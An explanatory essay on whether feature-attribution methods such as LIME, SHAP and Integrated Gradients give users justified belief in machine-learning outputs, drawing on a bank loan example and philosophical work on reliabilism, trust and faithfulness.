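# Whether feature-attribution explanations give users justified belief in model outputs

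## What a feature attribution is and what belief it is asked to justify

A feature attribution is a set of scores, one for each input to a machine-learning model, meant to measure how much each input contributed to one particular output. For a model that reads X-rays, the scores attach to patches of the image, and for a model that assesses loan applications, they attach to entries such as income and existing debt. Most attributions are post-hoc explanations, which means that a separate procedure computes them for a finished model without changing it. Researchers developed them because the most accurate models are often too complex for anyone to read directly. Two of the best-known procedures, LIME and SHAP, date from 2016 and 2017 and remain in routine use. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) lists applications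 of such methods in neuroscience, physics, economics, medicine and sociology, among other fields. People who must act on a model's output are also shown attributions, often as a reason to accept that output, but it is disputed whether they are a good reason.

Suppose a bank's model estimates the chance that an applicant will default and recommends refusal above a threshold. A loan officer opens an application and reads "refuse". The screen shows an estimated default risk of 62 per cent, compared with an average of 20 per cent for past applicants. A ranked list breaks down the 42-point difference: low income adds 25 points, existing debt adds 12 and a short credit history adds 5. The officer has thought for years that income and debt are what matters, and she accepts the recommendation.

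She could hold any of three beliefs after reading the list:

- **The output is correct.** This applicant really is a bad risk.
- **The model is reliable.** Over many applicants, its estimates mostly turn out right.
- **The model used these factors.** Its estimate for this applicant depended on income, debt and credit history, in roughly the proportions shown.

The officer acts on her belief about the output, so that is the belief that needs justifying. Her beliefs about the model's reliability and about the factors it used matter because they might help justify it, but neither is guaranteed to. A model that is right about nine applicants in ten may be wrong about this one. An attribution may accurately describe how the model depends on a factor that has no bearing on default. The officer will also seldom find out from experience whether she was right to refuse a loan, because a refused applicant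 has no loan to repay or default on.

Oh and Jin distinguish a model's reliability from an explanation's accuracy by the evidence used to assess each. An assessor judges reliability by comparing the model's predictions with what happened in the world, but judges an explanation by comparing it only with the model. They add that even perfect results on both assessments would not establish that the world works as the model does, for instance that low income causes default. The officer does not need this causal claim to be right about one applicant, though a list headed by "low income" makes it easy to assume.

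An explanation could also bear more directly on a single output. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, imagine a classifier that is 50 per cent accurate, no better than a coin toss, but is right more often about some groups of cases than others. An explanation that revealed this pattern would let a user pick out the outputs worth accepting, even though the model as a whole had not improved. To use a list of factors this way, the loan officer would have to know how those factors correlate with the model's mistakes, which the list for one applicant does not show.

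### How LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients work

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME treats the model as a black box, so running it requires only feeding the model inputs and collecting its outputs. It relies on the idea that a very complicated function may still resemble a simple one near a single point.

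1. Recode the input as a row of on/off switches. In a text each switch is a word, present or absent. In an image it is a patch of similar pixels, which turns grey when the switch is off. For a loan application, a switch could be on when an entry keeps the applicant's own value and off when a reference value replaces it.
2. Perturb the input: turn off a random selection of switches, and repeat this thousands of times to get thousands of variants.
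3. Query the model on every variant and record each output.
4. Weight each variant by its closeness to the original, with the formula $\pi_x(z)=\exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$. Here $D$ is a distance, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls off.
5. Fit a sparse linear model to the recorded outputs, allowing at most $K$ of the switches a non-zero coefficient. Those coefficients are the explanation.

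The fit minimises the weighted squared error

$$\sum_{z,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2,$$

where $f$ is the original model, $g$ is the linear one, $z$ is a variant and $z'$ is its row of switches. With 5,000 variants, explaining one output of a forest of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop.

Ribeiro and colleagues point out two weaknesses in their own method. First, the features it switches on and off may be the wrong kind to explain the output. For example, if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no selection of patches will explain the label, because the tone belongs to the whole picture. Second, the model may be so nonlinear near the input that no linear model fits it well. They suggest estimating how well the linear model matches the original on the perturbed variants and showing users that estimate, which a ranked list of features alone leaves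 out.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, borrows a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint project among its members. The features play the part of the members. What they divide is the difference between the model's output for this input and its output at a baseline, the reference input or set of inputs against which the method measures contributions. In the loan example the baseline is the average over past applicants. Write $F$ for the set of all features and $v(S)$ for the model's output when only the features in the subset $S$ are known. The score of feature $i$ is

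$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracketed term is the change in output from adding feature $i$ to those already in $S$. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. So the score is the average effect of adding feature $i$ across all orderings of the features.

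For example, suppose a model takes income and savings, each coded as 1 for high and 0 for low, and outputs 1 ("approve") if both are high and 0 otherwise. The baseline is (0,0) and the applicant is (1,1). We can move from the baseline to the applicant in two orders, changing either income or savings first.

| Order | Change when income is added | Change when savings are added |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then savings | 0 | 1 |
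| Savings, then income | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The formula gives the same result. For income, the empty set has weight $0!\,1!/2!=1/2$ and a change of 0, while the set containing savings has weight $1!\,0!/2!=1/2$ and a change of 1, so $\phi_{\text{income}}=0.5$. By symmetry savings also get 0.5, and the two scores add up to 1, the difference between the baseline output and the applicant's. The 0.5 for income is the average of the two changes, so it does not mean that high income produces half an approval by itself. High income without savings does not change this model's output. The score also depends on the baseline. If the baseline were an applicant with low income and high savings, (0,1), income would get 1 and savings 0.

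Real models have more features, and most cannot run with entries missing. Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the expected output given the known features, and in practice approximate it, for instance by assuming that the features are independent. They also prove that, among attributions that take the form of a sum of feature scores, only the Shapley values satisfy three conditions: the scores add up to the output (in the officer's list, 25, 12 and 5 make up the 42 points), an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so as to depend on it at least as much. The theorem takes the treatment of missing features as given, so somebody still has to choose it. In a second theorem, they link SHAP to LIME by proving that LIME's regression yields Shapley values with a different weighting of the variants and no penalty for complexity.

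Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, is for neural networks, and it uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as one input changes slightly. The gradient at the input alone can mislead. If an output climbs from 0 to 1 as a feature goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, the gradient at a feature value of 2 is zero, although the feature accounts for the entire rise. The method therefore adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

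$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

These scores, too, sum to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, but they can differ from the Shapley values. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1,x_2)$, which on zeros and ones is the same as the approval model above, with baseline (0,0) and input (1,3). Integrated Gradients credits the whole output to $x_1$, the smaller of the two, while the Shapley method gives each feature one half. They call a preference for either result somewhat subjective. They also claimed that Integrated Gradients was the only method satisfying certain axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to this claim, and offers four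 other sets of axioms that do single out the method within a class of methods. Axioms of this kind narrow the choice of method but provide no assurance about any particular loan.

All three methods calculate their scores from the model $f$ without using the true outcome. They therefore produce a list whether a refusal is mistaken or sound, and the scores add up equally well in either case. If the list supports the officer's belief that the applicant is a bad risk, it can do so only in combination with other information, such as what she knows about lending or about the model's past performance.

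### The claim in the 2016 LIME paper

Ribeiro and colleagues based LIME on the premise that the user brings something to the explanation. They distinguished trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once deployed. They proposed explanations of individual predictions to address the first kind of trust. For the second, they proposed a set of such explanations, which an algorithm selects so that together they cover the features that matter across many cases.

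In the LIME paper's first example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME marks sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can compare these symptoms with her medical knowledge and accept or reject the prediction on that basis. An explanation can also expose a fault in the model. A patient's ID number may happen to predict the diagnosis in the training data, and the fault is obvious if the explanation lists the ID number first. Another example is a text classifier trained to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity. It had an accuracy of 94 per cent on held-out data, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. It is a spurious feature, meaning an input that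 predicts the right answer in the training data but has no stable connection with it. Anyone who sees it near the top of the list has grounds to doubt the classifier, even if its test accuracy is high.

In a contrasting image example, Google's Inception network was shown a picture containing an acoustic guitar and gave "electric guitar" as its most probable label, at 0.32 against 0.24 for "acoustic guitar". LIME highlighted the fretboard. Ribeiro and colleagues comment that such an explanation "enhances trust in the classifier (even if the top predicted class is wrong)", because it shows the network behaving reasonably. This may be a fair remark about the model, since a fretboard is a sensible feature to use when looking for guitars. But the explanation is not a good reason to believe the label, because it looked sensible even though the label was false. The paper supports its broader claim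 with simulated users and with experiments in which people used explanations to compare, repair and criticise classifiers.

The claim has since become common in practice and in policy. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, observe that people cite explanations to justify both the use of an AI system and its specific decisions. They find both arguments questionable because explanations can be misleading or uninformative, and because the same decision on the same input can have many different explanations.

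### Justified belief, faithfulness and agreement

A belief is justified when the person holds it on grounds that make it likely to be true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Justification* contrasts two people who believe that the sky is blue, one because she is looking at it and the other because he read it in a horoscope. Both are right, but only the first is justified. A justified belief can also be false. Someone who reads the time from a clock that has always kept good time has good grounds for her belief, even on the day the clock stops. If a colleague then tells her that it stopped this morning, she loses that justification. Philosophers call such information a defeater, which is anything that removes or weakens the justification a belief would otherwise have. They disagree over whether a person must be able to cite her grounds. Reliabilists hold that it is enough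 for the belief to come from a process that mostly produces true beliefs.

So being right about this applicant doesn't show that the loan officer's belief was justified, because she may have been right by luck, as the horoscope reader was.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation matches what the model's output depended on. People's explanations can also be unfaithful, as when a manager tells a rejected candidate that she had too little experience, when in fact he stopped reading at the name of her university. The reason he gave is respectable and may be true, but his decision did not depend on it. For attributions, faithfulness comes in degrees. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023) measures it as the share of points around an input at which the explanation's simple model and the original model give the same or a similar output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable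 NLP Systems*, argue for a graded standard because an explanation is an approximation and must lose some information.

Agreement is the match between the factors an explanation names and those the user already thinks should matter. For example, a man recommends a fish restaurant because it buys from the harbour every morning. His friend, who has always believed that freshness makes a fish restaurant good, finds the reason convincing and books a table without asking whether the man has ever eaten there. Research papers use several terms for agreement or closely related properties. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* calls it alignment with prior knowledge. Jacovi and Goldberg use "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is to people, and *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible regardless of whether the model was correct or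 the explanation is faithful.

The loan officer can judge agreement, but not faithfulness, by reading the list. Jacovi and Goldberg remark that people who understood the model well enough to check the explanation would not need one. They worry that users will mistake a convincing explanation for a faithful one. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst case, because the judge bases a legal decision on it.

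An explanation can also help a user without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights than without them, because sensible-looking highlights would go with correct outputs, but the highlights would give a false account of the model every time. Similarly, if the officer's lists looked sensible for good recommendations and odd for bad ones, their appearance would be evidence about the output, even though she had learned nothing true about which factors the model used. Because the benefit would depend entirely on that correlation, she would need some reason to think it holds for her bank's model.

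### Trust and warranted trust

Much of the research measures trust, which is an attitude of the user. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* separates it from trustworthiness, a property of whoever or whatever is trusted, and distinguishes two ways in which trust can be warranted. Trust is justified if it rests on good evidence, and well-grounded if it goes to someone who is in fact trustworthy. It can be justified without being well-grounded, since good evidence sometimes supports trusting a person who will let one down. A feeling of confidence guarantees neither. If the officer feels more confident after reading the list, she may still have no more reason than before to refuse the loan.

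How a user acts on an output is a separate question from whether she is justified in believing it. She over-relies on the model if she accepts a wrong output, and she relies on it appropriately if she accepts correct outputs and rejects wrong ones.

Jacovi, Miller and colleagues define warranted trust more strictly, in causal terms. Trust in a model is warranted only if the model's trustworthiness causes it. Their example of unwarranted trust is a user who trusts a model because its interface is polished. Well-funded projects tend to have both good interfaces and good models, so the model this user trusts will often happen to be good. But the trust is unwarranted even then, because the user would trust the model just as much if it were worse.

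They describe two ways warranted trust can arise. Extrinsic trust rests on a model's behaviour under evaluation, as patients trust a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. It requires that the evaluation cases resemble those the user will face. Intrinsic trust rests on the model's reasoning process. The user must understand the model's true reasoning, and that reasoning must match her prior view of good reasoning. In the terms used above, she needs a faithful explanation as well as agreement, and the loan officer has checked only agreement. The paper also assumes that a model is more trustworthy because its reasoning matches the user's priors. It gives little argument for this beyond a comparison with a doctor who cites respectable studies, and the assumption can hold only as far as the user's priors are sound.

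Their causal definition also suggests a test, which is to measure how much users trust the model, change its real quality, for example by handicapping it, and measure their trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted. The bank could run this test by replacing the model, without telling the officer, with a worse one whose lists still put income and debt at the top. If she kept accepting refusals at the same rate, her acceptance had depended on the list, and the bank could not have used it to judge the model's quality.

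## Philosophical arguments about reasons and records of accuracy

### Believing an output because of the model's record

The bank could also remove the list of factors and show the officer only how often the model has been right. Several philosophers hold that a good enough record would justify her in believing the model's outputs without any explanation. Similarly, someone who has found that a thermometer agrees with a more accurate one has good grounds for believing its readings, even if she doesn't know how it works.

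The most developed version of this view is computational reliabilism, which Durán and Formanek proposed in 2018 for computer simulations. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (Schmidt and Blatt, 2026) explains that, on this account, a person's belief in a result is justified if it comes from a reliable computational process. Durán and Jongsma applied the account to medical AI in 2021. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) reports their example of a system that sets chemotherapy doses. In their example, if the system is reliable, a doctor is justified in trusting that a given dose is right, however opaque the algorithm is.

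Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence that a system is reliable: verification and validation, robustness analysis, the history of successful and unsuccessful uses, and expert knowledge. Buijsman illustrates the last with a system that scores people's criminality from photographs of their faces. The system might do well on a technical test and still not count as reliable, because experts have grounds to think that face shape does not indicate criminality. Computational reliabilism therefore leaves some room for judgements about which inputs are sensible, although it does not require an explanation of each output.

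London (2019) and Krishnan (2020), both of whom Buijsman discusses, also put reliability first. London writes about medicine, where doctors have often used effective treatments without knowing why they work. He argues that where people do not understand the underlying causes, choosing an explainable system over a more accurate one can harm patients through missed diagnoses or needless tests. Krishnan examines the purposes for which people want explanations and argues that they can be served by other means. In her view, reliability is enough to justify belief, and the distribution of outcomes across groups is enough to reveal discrimination.

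London's argument counts against replacing an accurate model with a simpler one. It has less force against post-hoc attributions, because computing them doesn't change the model or its accuracy. The bank's final decisions might still become less accurate if the attributions led officers to overrule the model when it was right.

It is also unclear who has to know about the record. On simple reliabilism, the officer's belief can be justified even if nobody has checked the model, as long as the model is reliable. Schmidt and Blatt point out that computational reliabilism is more demanding, because it requires people to give explicit reasons for thinking the process reliable. They also argue that the process includes the person who reads the output. In their example, a robot's screen displays "door, 100%". An inexperienced operator may conclude that there is certainly a door, while someone who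 knows the system's limits will be more cautious. Whether the process is reliable can therefore depend on who reads the display.

This matters for the loan officer, whose screen shows a default risk of 62 per cent. Suppose that 62 in every 100 applicants with this estimate would default. If she takes "refuse" to mean that the applicant will default, she will be wrong about the other 38, even though the estimates are accurate. A good record supports the belief that the applicant is a bad risk, but it gives much weaker support to the belief that he will default.

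### Whether an explanation is also necessary

*On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (Holm, 2023) distinguishes two positions on when a clinician may use the output of a black-box system. On the Validation View, she is justified if the system has passed the standards of safety and reliability used for drugs and medical devices. On the Explanation View, she is justified only if she gets a post-hoc explanation that lets her understand why the system produced the output. The first view gives a sufficient condition and the second a necessary one, so they conflict over systems that have passed validation but come without explanations.

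Supporters of the Validation View compare black-box systems to drugs. Doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism remains unknown after decades of research, because randomised trials have shown that they work. If a black-box system has passed equally demanding tests, it seems arbitrary to require more.

Holm defends the Explanation View, but only for some decisions. He starts from evidence-based medicine, which combines the best research evidence with the clinician's expertise and the patient's values. Clinicians usually respect those values through shared decision-making, in which they discuss the options with the patient using shared information. Holm borrows a case from Bjerring and Busch in which an opaque system ranks the treatments for a woman with breast cancer. It recommends removing both breasts and lists the side effects to expect. The clinician knows the system is accurate but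 cannot tell the patient why this operation is likely to have better results than the alternatives. Holm thinks the system's accuracy is not enough to justify deferring to it here.

He concedes to the Validation View that adequate validation may justify the clinician in thinking that the system has got the answer right, and that in some cases she may be justified in deferring to it on that basis alone. He holds that more is needed "insofar as SDM [shared decision-making] principles are in play". His argument therefore concerns what a clinician needs to deliberate with a patient, and it gives no reason to think that an unexplained output is less likely to be true.

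The argument therefore does little to show that the loan officer needs an explanation to be justified in her belief, because she and the applicant are not choosing together among options based on his values. Even in the breast cancer case, a feature attribution probably would not provide what is missing. A list headed by tumour size and family history might accurately describe what influenced the ranking, but the patient would still not know why those facts favour removing both breasts over a smaller operation unless the clinician could explain the medical connection herself.

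### Accuracy on cases like this one

The Validation View has its own difficulty, because a model's accuracy depends on the cases used to measure it. Suppose the bank knows how 1,000 past applicants turned out and finds that the model was right about 900 of them. It was right about 855 of the 900 employees, or 95 per cent, but only 45 of the 100 self-employed applicants. The overall figure of 90 per cent is correct, but if today's applicant is self-employed, the model is less likely to be right than a coin toss.

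Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, raises this problem for reliabilism in general. A reliabilist measures a process by the share of its uses that produce true beliefs, and usually assumes that all its uses count. Buijsman argues that almost no machine-learning model would meet this standard. Most possible inputs to an image classifier are meaningless patterns of pixels, and it will confidently label many of them. Models can also fail on realistic images. He cites a test by Alcorn and colleagues (2019) in which a vision model recognised vehicles perfectly in their usual positions but misclassified 97 per cent of possible poses, labelling an overturned school bus a snowplough. Accuracy can also change over time. During the Covid-19 pandemic, people suddenly bought garden equipment, which fraud-detection systems had learned to treat as suspicious.

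Buijsman nevertheless thinks that people can gain justified beliefs from such models, since they often perform very well on the inputs people use them for. He concludes that reliability has to be measured over a smaller range, restricted by the content of the belief and by how similar the input is to the actual one. The second restriction deals with the self-employed applicant. The first would matter if, say, the bank's model were right about 850 of the 900 applicants it recommended accepting, but only 50 of the 100 it recommended refusing. It would again be right 90 per cent of the time overall, but only half of its recommendations to refuse would be right.

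One might object that the officer is using a narrower process, such as believing this model about self-employed applicants, and that this narrower process is unreliable. Buijsman answers that most accounts of how to identify a process do not define it that narrowly. The user has the same evidence each time, that the system gave a certain output, and she may not know whether the current case is typical.

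The bank's practical remedy is to keep separate records for different kinds of applicant and for each recommendation. These records will be weakest for refusals, which the bank can seldom check. An attribution might help the bank decide which kinds of applicant to separate. If "self-employed" appears near the top of the list, it suggests a group whose record is worth checking, though the officer would still need the record itself.

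### Attributions as defeaters

An attribution could be more directly useful by giving the user a defeater, which is a reason to doubt an output she would otherwise be justified in believing. For example, a model that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays might have learned from the films of two hospitals, one of which treated many more pneumonia patients and printed a watermark in the corner of every film. A doctor at another hospital knows that the model has an excellent record and sees that it has classed her patient's film as pneumonia, but the attribution highlights a similar mark in the corner. The link between the mark and the disease may not hold at her hospital, so she loses much of her reason for believing that the patient is ill, although the attribution does not show that he is healthy.

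If an explanation shows that the model relied on a hospital's watermark, how much this weakens the doctor's reason to believe the output depends on where the film came from. At the hospital that prints the watermark, the mark is correlated with pneumonia. If 70 per cent of that hospital's films show the disease and the model flags every film, it will be right 70 per cent of the time. But it will not distinguish one patient from another, so the doctor learns no more from its output than from knowing which hospital the film came from.

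Ferrario and Loi, in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (2022), describe a similar case. An experienced dermatologist disagrees with an AI system about whether a skin lesion is cancerous. He hesitates to overrule it because it is more accurate on average than doctors with his experience. He then sees that the pixels that contributed most to its output are far from the lesion and decides to follow his own judgement.

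The dermatologist's decision to reject the output assumes that the highlighted pixels really influenced the model and that they have no connection with the disease. He cannot check the first assumption by looking at the picture, and he may be wrong about the second. Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, notes that an effective model might use features that researchers did not know were connected with skin cancer, in which case its explanations could suggest new hypotheses to test. If the skin around the lesion is informative in a way dermatologists have not noticed, the attribution would lead him to reject a correct output. He might still be justified in rejecting it, since misleading evidence can also defeat a belief.

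An attribution that reveals no such fault adds to the justification the doctor already had from the record only if the method would probably have exposed a fault had there been one. Otherwise, relying on it is like concluding that a house has no gas leak because a detector is silent, without knowing whether the detector works.

*Beyond Accuracy*, a 2026 paper, proposes a way to measure problems like the one in the watermark case. It defines a model's "Justification Deficit" as the degree to which its confident predictions depend on causally irrelevant features. In experiments on two benchmarks with known causal structure, high accuracy did not guarantee a low deficit. A bank or hospital could use the measure to look for such dependence across a whole model, rather than waiting for a user to notice it in one output. But someone must first know which features are causally irrelevant, and for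 loan defaults that is often uncertain. A reliabilist could also object to equating causal irrelevance with a lack of justification. A falling barometer does not cause a storm, but it is a good reason to expect one. Dependence on a non-causal feature is worrying mainly when the correlation might not hold, as happens when the X-ray model is used at another hospital.

### Explanations and the need to keep checking

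Ferrario and Loi mainly examine the common claim that explainability fosters trust in AI. They treat trust as the opposite of monitoring. Someone who fully trusts a system believes it is trustworthy and therefore relies on it with little or no checking. A doctor who has used a system many times, learned what errors it tends to make and discussed its design with the engineers may be justified in checking it less. If a doctor stops checking merely because his colleagues like the system, his trust is unjustified.

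To foster justified trust, explanations must indicate that the system is reliable, and so help justify the user's belief that it is trustworthy. They must also justify her in monitoring it less because of that belief. Ferrario and Loi, following Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, also require that the system's actual trustworthiness cause the belief.

They think it implausible that explanations meet either condition. People establish reliability by testing, and an explanation of an output does not represent it. A user who examines an explanation to see whether an output is suspect is still monitoring the system, and nothing about the explanation shows that she could safely stop. These arguments concern the nature of explanation and trust, so they would still apply to more accurate attribution methods.

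They also consider a patient who learns that developers used explanations to find and repair faults in a system. They argue that the explanations helped to improve the system, but that the patient's trust should depend on how the improved system performs in tests. It would be a mistake to rely more on an explainable model tested on a few limited datasets than on an unexplainable one that had succeeded on many more varied cases.

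The argument about monitoring depends on their definition of trust. Someone who checks an output before believing it may have a better justified belief than someone who never checks, even though she trusts the system less in their sense. So explanations might help the officer form justified beliefs without giving her a reason to monitor the system less. The argument about reliability is harder to answer. An attribution that exposes a model's reliance on a watermark can show that the model is likely to fail elsewhere, but more varied tests would show this too, along with how often it fails.

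Ferrario and Loi allow one exception, which concerns the public's trust in an AI system and its user as a pair. A doctor who understands a system better may be more likely to reject its outputs when they are wrong. The pair would then be more reliable, and patients could have reason to trust it precisely because the doctor does not trust the system completely. Ferrario and Loi also call explainability a meaningful proxy for the pair's reliability, since large amounts of test data on individual doctors using AI are hard to obtain. This conclusion is premature, because a proxy is useful only if there is evidence that it correlates with what it stands in for. Experiments are needed to establish whether users with explanations reject more of the wrong outputs.

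### Whether an attribution gives the model's reasons

When the officer reads "low income", she may treat it like a colleague's remark that the applicant earns too little. In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli defends a similar way of reading explanations. He observes that people assess one another's decisions by asking what the decision-maker believed and wanted. A city council can explain a limit on building heights by saying that it wanted to protect local parks and believed the limit was necessary. People don't ask for scans of the councillors' brains, although those brains are at least as complicated as a neural network. Zerilli argues that if machines take over such roles, people should normally hold them to the same standard of explanation.

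Zerilli relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, which means treating something as a rational agent with beliefs and desires in order to predict its behaviour more easily. For example, we can predict a chess computer's moves more easily by supposing that it wants to win than by calculating the flow of its electrons. Zerilli applies this to a neural network that assesses the risk that prisoners will reoffend. Suppose we credit it with the belief that prisoners are high-risk if they are over 21 and their offence ranks above 8 on a 10-point scale of seriousness, and low-risk otherwise. We can then predict that it will class an 18-year-old whose offence ranks 7 as low-risk. Such an explanation is short enough to understand, and we can compare its predictions with what the system does. He argues that in many cases this is enough to assess whether the decision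 was justified, even if the network's internal workings are quite different.

Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, rejects this account. He argues that explanations of black-box models fit neither of the two main kinds of theory about explaining an action by the agent's reasons. On causal and dispositional theories, reasons depend on states of the agent that can ground an attitude about what counts in favour of the action, and it is unclear how a black-box model's states could do this. On interpretative theories, the explanation must show the decision in a favourable light from the decision-maker's own point of view, and whoever gives it must be able to answer further questions about why something counted as a reason. Graff thinks that black-box models and the methods for explaining them do not meet these requirements. He would call the explanations causal,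 and he warns that calling them reasons may encourage over-reliance.

If the applicant is a medical student with a low income who starts work as a doctor next month, the officer could ask a colleague why low income should count against this applicant. The colleague might defend the judgement or withdraw it, whereas an attribution provides only the score.

Zerilli says that an explanation in terms of beliefs and desires does not by itself justify a decision. It lets someone who already knows the relevant field, such as prudent lending, judge whether the decision was good. It must also let that person predict what the system would do with other inputs. A ranked list of features for a single applicant may fail this test, because a loan officer who knows that low income added 25 points this time may have little idea what the model would do with a slightly higher income.

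An explanation can predict a model's outputs without naming the factors the model used. Zerilli mentions a risk-assessment tool that used 137 variables, although researchers could predict its outputs from a person's age and number of previous convictions. These two variables might predict the outputs well because they correlate with many of the others. If so, someone who took them to be the tool's reasons could be mistaken about what it used.

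### Rationalisations and idealised models

A related objection is that post-hoc explanations only rationalise an output, making it look sensible without describing how the model produced it. Holm cites the computer scientist Rudin, who claims that such explanations "must be wrong" because they misrepresent how the model arrives at its output. LIME's linear model, for example, computes a different function from the original model, so their outputs will sometimes differ. If this objection is right, a user who reads the linear model's coefficients gains only an illusion of understanding.

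Defenders of post-hoc explanation reply that scientists also explain things with models they know to be false. The ideal gas law, $PV=nRT$, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. It treats the molecules as if they took up no space and did not attract one another, which is untrue of every real gas. Students who learn the law still learn something about why a sealed container may burst when heated. The simplification even helps, because it leaves out forces that make little difference under ordinary conditions. Similarly, a linear explanation that gives most features a score of zero may draw attention to the few that made a difference to the output. If idealised models can provide understanding in physics, a LIME explanation should not be rejected merely because it differs from the model it explains.

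This is a good answer to the claim that post-hoc explanations must fail just because they are inaccurate, but it does not show that any particular explanation succeeds. Chemists know from measurement that the gas law works well at low pressure and badly when a gas is close to condensing. The loan officer has no comparable knowledge of where her list is a good approximation. Holm acknowledges this gap when he says the challenge is to produce explanations that meet the standards of validated scientific models, and he is optimistic that researchers may do so.

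The comparison also concerns only the officer's understanding of the model. Even if she understood perfectly why the model recommended refusal, that would not by itself show her that the applicant is a bad risk.

### Explanations as public justification

The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen doubts that scientists who use opaque AI can give other people the means to evaluate their conclusions, as scientists are expected to do. Peters quotes and answers her argument in *Living with Uncertainty* (2024). Koskinen holds that science depends on trust between people who can take responsibility for their results. If a researcher classifies a large body of data, somebody must be able to explain, on request, the basis of the classifications and the criteria for individual ones, and nobody can do this with an opaque system. In her view, post-hoc explanations do not solve the problem because they do not give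 other researchers everything they need to evaluate whether the result is valid.

Peters replies that this standard would rule out human experts too. He describes a neuroradiologist who makes a preliminary diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. She points to amyloid plaques in a particular region, her training on thousands of scans, and the high accuracy of her previous classifications. This seems a strong public justification, although neither she nor anyone else can inspect all the mental processes behind her diagnosis, and irrelevant features of the scan may have influenced her without her knowledge. Peters argues that an AI system could in principle come with the same kinds of support: highlighted features, details of its training and a measure of its accuracy.

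His comparison succeeds against a demand for complete transparency, since people cannot meet that demand either. But two of the radiologist's three reasons are her training and her record, which a supporter of the Validation View would also accept. The third, the plaques, is a good reason because medical research has independently linked them to Alzheimer's disease and another radiologist can look for them on the scan. A heat map over the same region would not show whether the model had responded to the plaques or to something else there. Holm calls this an interpretability gap and notes that clinicians are likely to fill it with whatever they consider important. He suggests that captions in ordinary language might narrow the gap. However, a caption could also be wrong about what the model had detected.

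Peters wants developers to work with scientific experts, have their models independently validated, monitor the models' performance, and make sure that the explanations are sufficiently faithful. He does not claim that accuracy alone is enough, or that current explanation methods already meet these standards. If the standards are met, scientists can trust the developers to a degree, much as they trust colleagues whose reasoning they cannot inspect. The loan officer could benefit from such an arrangement too, if somebody had tested the explanations for her bank's model and told her the results. Her justification would then depend partly on that person's testimony.

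### Checking a translation from an unknown language

Robbins doubts that anyone can carry out such tests. People use machine learning, he argues, to find patterns that they cannot put into words. An explanation has to translate those patterns into terms such as "income" or "whiskers", and nobody can judge the translation without knowing the original. Someone who knows no German, for example, cannot tell whether "have a nice day" is a good translation of a German sentence.

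In a wider discussion of when explanations are useful, Robbins divides outputs into those that people can verify and those that they cannot. People can check some outputs independently. Anyone can look at a picture to see whether it contains a cat, and a biopsy can show whether a mole is cancerous. People can judge other outputs, such as moves in a game, by whether they lead to a win. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that seemed strange at the time, but the rest of the game showed how good it was. Robbins counts the output of generative AI as non-verifiable, along with the choice of a best or good option, such as the best candidate for a job. Even if the person hired does well, a rejected candidate might have done better.

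He concludes that explanations add nothing of ethical value in either case. If a doctor can order a biopsy, she does not need to know why the system called the mole cancerous. If nobody can verify an output, its worth depends on the considerations behind it, and an explanation would have to report those correctly. He compares relying on such an explanation to judging a hiring decision by asking an outside committee to guess how the real committee reached it, without speaking to its members.

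The division between verifiable and non-verifiable outputs is not always clear, because many outputs can be checked in principle but go unchecked in practice when the user follows them. A doctor will probably order a biopsy if the model outputs "cancerous" but may not if it outputs "benign", so a missed cancer can go unchecked. Robbins classifies loan rejections as non-verifiable, yet whether someone repays a loan is a matter of fact, which the bank learns only about the applicants it accepts. Users might especially want explanations for such outputs.

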